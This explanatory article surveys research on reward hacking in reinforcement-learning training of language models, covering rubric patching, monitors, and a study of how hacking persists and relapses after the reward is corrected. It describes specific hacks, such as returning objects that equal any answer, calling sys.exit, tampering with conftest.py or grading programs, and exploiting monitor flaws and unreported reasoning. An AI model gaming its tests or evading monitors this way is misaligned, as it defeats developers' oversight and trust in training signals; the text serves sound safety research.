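| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 20% | 67% | 99% | Nearly 100% |

An engineer who reads five random rollouts will usually miss a hack that occurs in 5% of all rollouts. She can improve her odds by reading only rollouts that passed. If 20% of all rollouts pass and a quarter of those passes are hacks, reading five passing rollouts gives her a 76% chance of seeing one, which is higher than her chance from reading twenty random rollouts.

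A reviewer is much less likely to find a reward hack if she doesn't know which task to look at. If one task in a hundred has a faulty grader, and 5% of that task's rollouts exploit it, twenty rollouts drawn from all the tasks have about a 1% chance of including the hack. She would need to read about 1,400 rollouts for a 50% chance of seeing it.

These figures also assume that she recognises the hack when she sees it. If she recognises it only half the time, her chance of catching it after twenty rollouts of the affected task falls from 64% to 40%. A deleted test file is easy to spot, but Wang and colleagues note that hacks of rubrics are often subtle and may exploit several of the judge's biases at once.

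### Adding criteria at every training step

The argument for patching is that a policy's behavior is hard to predict. A doctor who writes a rubric before training has to imagine bad answers, whereas a developer midway through training has thousands of real ones. Some researchers have therefore automated patching by having a model read the policy's answers and add criteria throughout the run.

In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI started from human-written rubrics for 1,500 everyday prompts, with about 10 criteria each, and 1,864 science and mathematics prompts, with about 18 each. Because Scale AI is a data vendor, these rubrics are probably closer to contractors' commercial work than most of the published evidence is.

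In one example, the question is how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives 9 points for saying that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant remark about solubility gets the same 9 points as one that usefully explains that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. Someone reading both answers side by side can easily see the difference and write a criterion for it.

The method makes this comparison automatically. For each prompt, it pairs eight answers from the current policy with eight from an earlier version or from the original model. A language model lists the differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria. It then merges duplicates, leaving about eight new criteria. The judge applies these along with the human-written criteria before the policy's next update.

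The team trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with different rubrics. One copy's rubric combined the human-written criteria with the fixed general requirements from Viswanathan and colleagues' checklist method. In the last column below, the comparison answers came from an earlier version of the policy.

| Test | Before training | Human-written rubrics | With fixed general criteria | With criteria added during training |
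|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, win rate | 30.0 | 46.4 | 44.4 | 55.0 |
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 28.2 | 28.0 | 30.3 | 30.4 |
| Arena-Hard, win rate | 50.0 | 52.4 | 53.8 | 56.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond, accuracy | 34.7 | 36.2 | 36.6 | 38.1 |
| GSM8K, accuracy | 79.2 | 79.9 | 80.1 | 80.5 |

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure how often a judge prefers the model's answer to another model's, while GPQA-Diamond and GSM8K have checkable answers in science and mathematics. The AlpacaEval gain over human-written rubrics is 8.6 points but shrinks to 2.4 after adjusting for length, so much of it may come from longer answers. On the adjusted measure, the fixed criteria did almost as well as the new ones. The 1.9-point gain on GPQA-Diamond amounts to about four of its 198 questions.

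Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to add missing criteria. Let $g_U$ be the average update that a complete rubric would produce and $g_R$ the update from the actual rubric. Then

$$\lVert g_U-g_R\rVert\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\rVert^2}\;\sum_{k\ \text{missing}}|w_k|$$

The square root measures how strongly the probability of an answer responds to changes in the model's parameters, and the sum is the total weight of the missing criteria. Adding a correct missing criterion lowers the upper limit on the update's error. However, the formula assumes that the existing criteria are all correct and that the judge applies them perfectly. A new criterion that is wrong or repeats an old one adds an error that the formula doesn't include.

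Models sometimes write mistaken criteria. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests model-written rubrics on questions that the available evidence can't settle, where an honest answer has to say so. In one case, an answer that confidently gave a probability of 0.0% earned 64 more points than the honest one. Training on such a rubric would teach the policy to invent results.

### Penalties for hacks as they appear

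In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) used changing rubrics to train an 8-billion-parameter model that searches the web and scientific papers and writes reports with citations. Language models wrote most of the rubrics. GPT-4.1 first wrote criteria for each question from the results of a web search, and these criteria stayed in the rubric throughout training. At every training step, GPT-4.1 also read the answers of the model being trained and proposed two kinds of new criteria. Positive criteria reward useful information that some answers contain but the rubric lacks. Negative criteria penalise unwanted behaviour, such as copying sources word for word so that every citation matches its source.

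The list of criteria would soon become too long to grade, so after each round the method drops any added criterion on which all answers got the same score. It ranks the other added criteria by how much their scores vary and keeps only the top ones.

Training without the added criteria lowered the average score on three benchmarks by up to 2 points, and the gap widened as training went on. The team attributes the gap to new knowledge that the policy finds, so the result doesn't show how well the negative criteria prevent hacking. In shorter runs with fixed rubrics, criteria that GPT-4.1 wrote from search results raised the average from 54.7 to 56.7, while criteria it wrote from memory raised it to 55.6.

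The rule for dropping criteria can remove a criterion that has successfully stopped a reward hack. Once the policy stops copying its sources, every answer gets the same score on the copying criterion, so the method drops it. Copying then goes unpenalized until the rubric writer notices it again.

*AMARIS* (2026) avoids this problem for the most important criteria by keeping them unchanged as anchors and revising only the rest. The doctor's penalty for dangerous doses would be a natural anchor. The model that revises the rubric also records lessons from past hacks, such as a criterion for wit that had encouraged sarcasm. Its instructions cap the total reward and discourage drastic changes while the policy is learning well, because such changes can destabilise training.

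Changing the rubric also makes the reward harder to interpret. When a new criterion takes effect, the average reward may fall even though the answers are no worse, and a later rise may come from an easier rubric. To measure progress, a developer needs a separate set of questions with a grader that stays the same. Rezaei and colleagues did this by keeping the new criteria out of their evaluation rubrics.

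### What the policy keeps after the reward is corrected

By the time an engineer patches a hack, training has already reinforced it. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, tested how much of the learned behavior remains. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on about 3,200 programming-contest problems with a deliberately faulty grader. Its tests were incomplete, and the policy could also cheat by returning an object that compares as equal to any expected answer, calling `sys.exit` to stop the program early, or interfering with the tests through `conftest.py`.

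The researchers counted a solution as a hack if it passed at least 80% of the faulty grader's tests but less than 10% of a complete set. The policy's pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100, then fell to 12%. Hacks reached 25% of solutions around step 164 and later levelled off near 65%.

During training, the team also asked the policy three questions about each hack in a fixed collection: whether the program solved the problem, whether the grader would accept it, and how it got past the tests. Two other models scored the replies. The knowledge score is the share of hacks for which all three replies were good. It passed 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before hacking became common. When fewer than 5% of a checkpoint's solutions were hacks but its knowledge score was high, an average of 37% of solutions were hacks 20 steps later. A developer could use such questions as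 an early warning, but only for kinds of hacks it already has examples of.

Around step 180, when 40% of solutions were hacks, the team made copies of the policy and continued training them with different rewards:

| Reward after step 180 | Share of hacks | Knowledge score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| The same faulty tests | Near 65% | 0.78 |
| The complete tests | 3% | 0.71 |
| Random rewards | 4–7% | About 0.15 |

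Correcting the reward stopped most of the hacking within 20 steps, and about half of the solutions were again honest and correct. But the policy could still explain the hacks almost as well as before. After 80 steps on the complete tests, the researchers brought the faulty grader back. Hacks reached 25% of solutions in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

The retained knowledge plausibly caused this relapse, but it may not be the only cause. About 3% of solutions were still hacks when the faulty grader returned, so a group of sixteen rollouts had a 39% chance of containing one for GRPO to reinforce, whereas the original model first had to discover the tricks. Engineers wouldn't normally restore a faulty grader, but the policy may encounter the same fault in another vendor's environment or in the next batch of tasks. It would then probably exploit the fault much sooner than an untrained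 model.

Partial patches did little to stop the hacking. In three other copies, Beigi and colleagues closed two of the tricks and left one open. Within 60 steps, between 49% and 61% of solutions used the remaining trick. The policy had been hacking before the change, so it didn't need to learn a new approach. An engineer who finds one way of interfering with the tests should therefore look for others before resuming training.

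### Which checkpoint to resume from

Resuming from the latest checkpoint preserves the training already done. In the experiment by Beigi and colleagues, the share of honest solutions recovered quickly this way, but the new grader was complete and 60% of solutions weren't yet hacks. If an engineer waits until 98% of rollouts are hacks, and half of the rest are correct, only 1% of rollouts earn a reward after the patch. A group of sixteen rollouts then has a 15% chance of containing a success, and the policy learns nothing from the other groups.

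Restarting from an earlier checkpoint avoids this problem but discards the training done since then, and the checkpoint has to be early enough. At step 150, hacks were not yet common, but the knowledge score had already passed 0.35. Step 100 or so would have been a better place to restart, because the policy was at its best on the complete tests and was only beginning to explain how the hacks worked. The team didn't try restarting from earlier checkpoints, so nobody knows whether the policy would then have relapsed more slowly. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that hacking can spread to other misbehaviour, which is another reason to go back to an earlier checkpoint.

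### Patches that punish honest work

A developer can add a monitor that looks for known hacks in every rollout instead of repairing each grader. The developer can then either penalize the flagged rollouts by lowering their reward or screen them out of the update. *Steering RL Training* finds that penalties prevent more hacking than screening, but that with less accurate monitors they also do more damage to the model's coding ability.

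False alarms may explain the damage. Suppose 2% of rollouts are hacks, and a monitor catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of honest rollouts. Out of 1,000 rollouts, it flags 18 hacks and 49 honest rollouts, so 73% of flagged rollouts are honest. Penalties teach the policy to avoid whatever triggered those false alarms. Screening discards the same honest rollouts but doesn't push the policy away from them.

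A monitor is also a grader, with errors of its own. In the same experiments, some policies learned to exploit flaws in the monitor. Patching removes the hacks that people or monitors notice, so the ones that remain are harder to notice. Reading the policy's written reasoning may not reveal them either. When Beigi and colleagues obtained explanations of hacks by direct questioning, about a third of those explanations were missing from the reasoning that the policy wrote during training.

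Fixing some faults requires changing how the reward combines its parts. In the run that *What Broke & Why* describes, adjusting the weights only replaced one hack with another, because the policy could still earn behaviour points for a wrong answer. The proposed fix awards behaviour points only when the answer is correct. Similarly, the doctor could count the points for helpful advice only if the dose is safe. But the whole reward then depends on the correctness check, so an error in that check does more harm.

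### Why a fixed grader may not last

*The Verification Horizon* argues that developers can never finish patching a grader. People often can't state everything they want until they see an answer that lacks it, so every grader leaves something out. As the policy improves, it gets better at finding these gaps. A grader can also stop being useful without any hacking, once nearly all rollouts pass. The Qwen Team concludes that developers have to keep improving the grader along with the policy.

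The team also argues that each existing type of grader lacks one of three properties: low cost at scale, close agreement with what the user wants, and resistance to exploitation. Unit tests are cheap and fairly hard to exploit but check only a small part of what users want. Model judges are cheap and can assess much more, but a stronger policy can exploit them. Human experts are accurate and hard to exploit but can't grade millions of rollouts.

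The team's own work supports part of this argument. Its policy still retrieved published fixes after the team closed the obvious leaks. The policy also tampered with the grading program in 8% of rollouts, though those rollouts passed less often than average. On web-design tasks, judges that only read the code could be exploited with longer code. The team therefore built a judge that opens the page in a browser and uses it as a visitor would, and reports that this judge resists the exploit.

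These cases show that particular graders failed, but not that every fixed grader must fail. The Qwen Team also cites Rice's theorem, a result in computer science which implies that no program can decide for every possible program whether it behaves correctly. But a grader for the hotel-booking task only has to be right about the programs the policy writes. For a narrow task with an exact answer, a good set of tests could keep working for an entire training run. The argument against fixed graders is stronger for open-ended work such as medical advice, where a better policy can produce kinds of answers the rubric's writer never saw.

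Developers who accept the argument would need to pay contractors to maintain graders as well as deliver them. A contract could have the doctor review a sample of high-scoring answers each week during training and revise the rubric. At $100 an hour, two hours a week for ten weeks would cost $2,000, the top of the usual price range for an entire task. A developer could afford that for a fault that affects hundreds of tasks, but probably not for every task.
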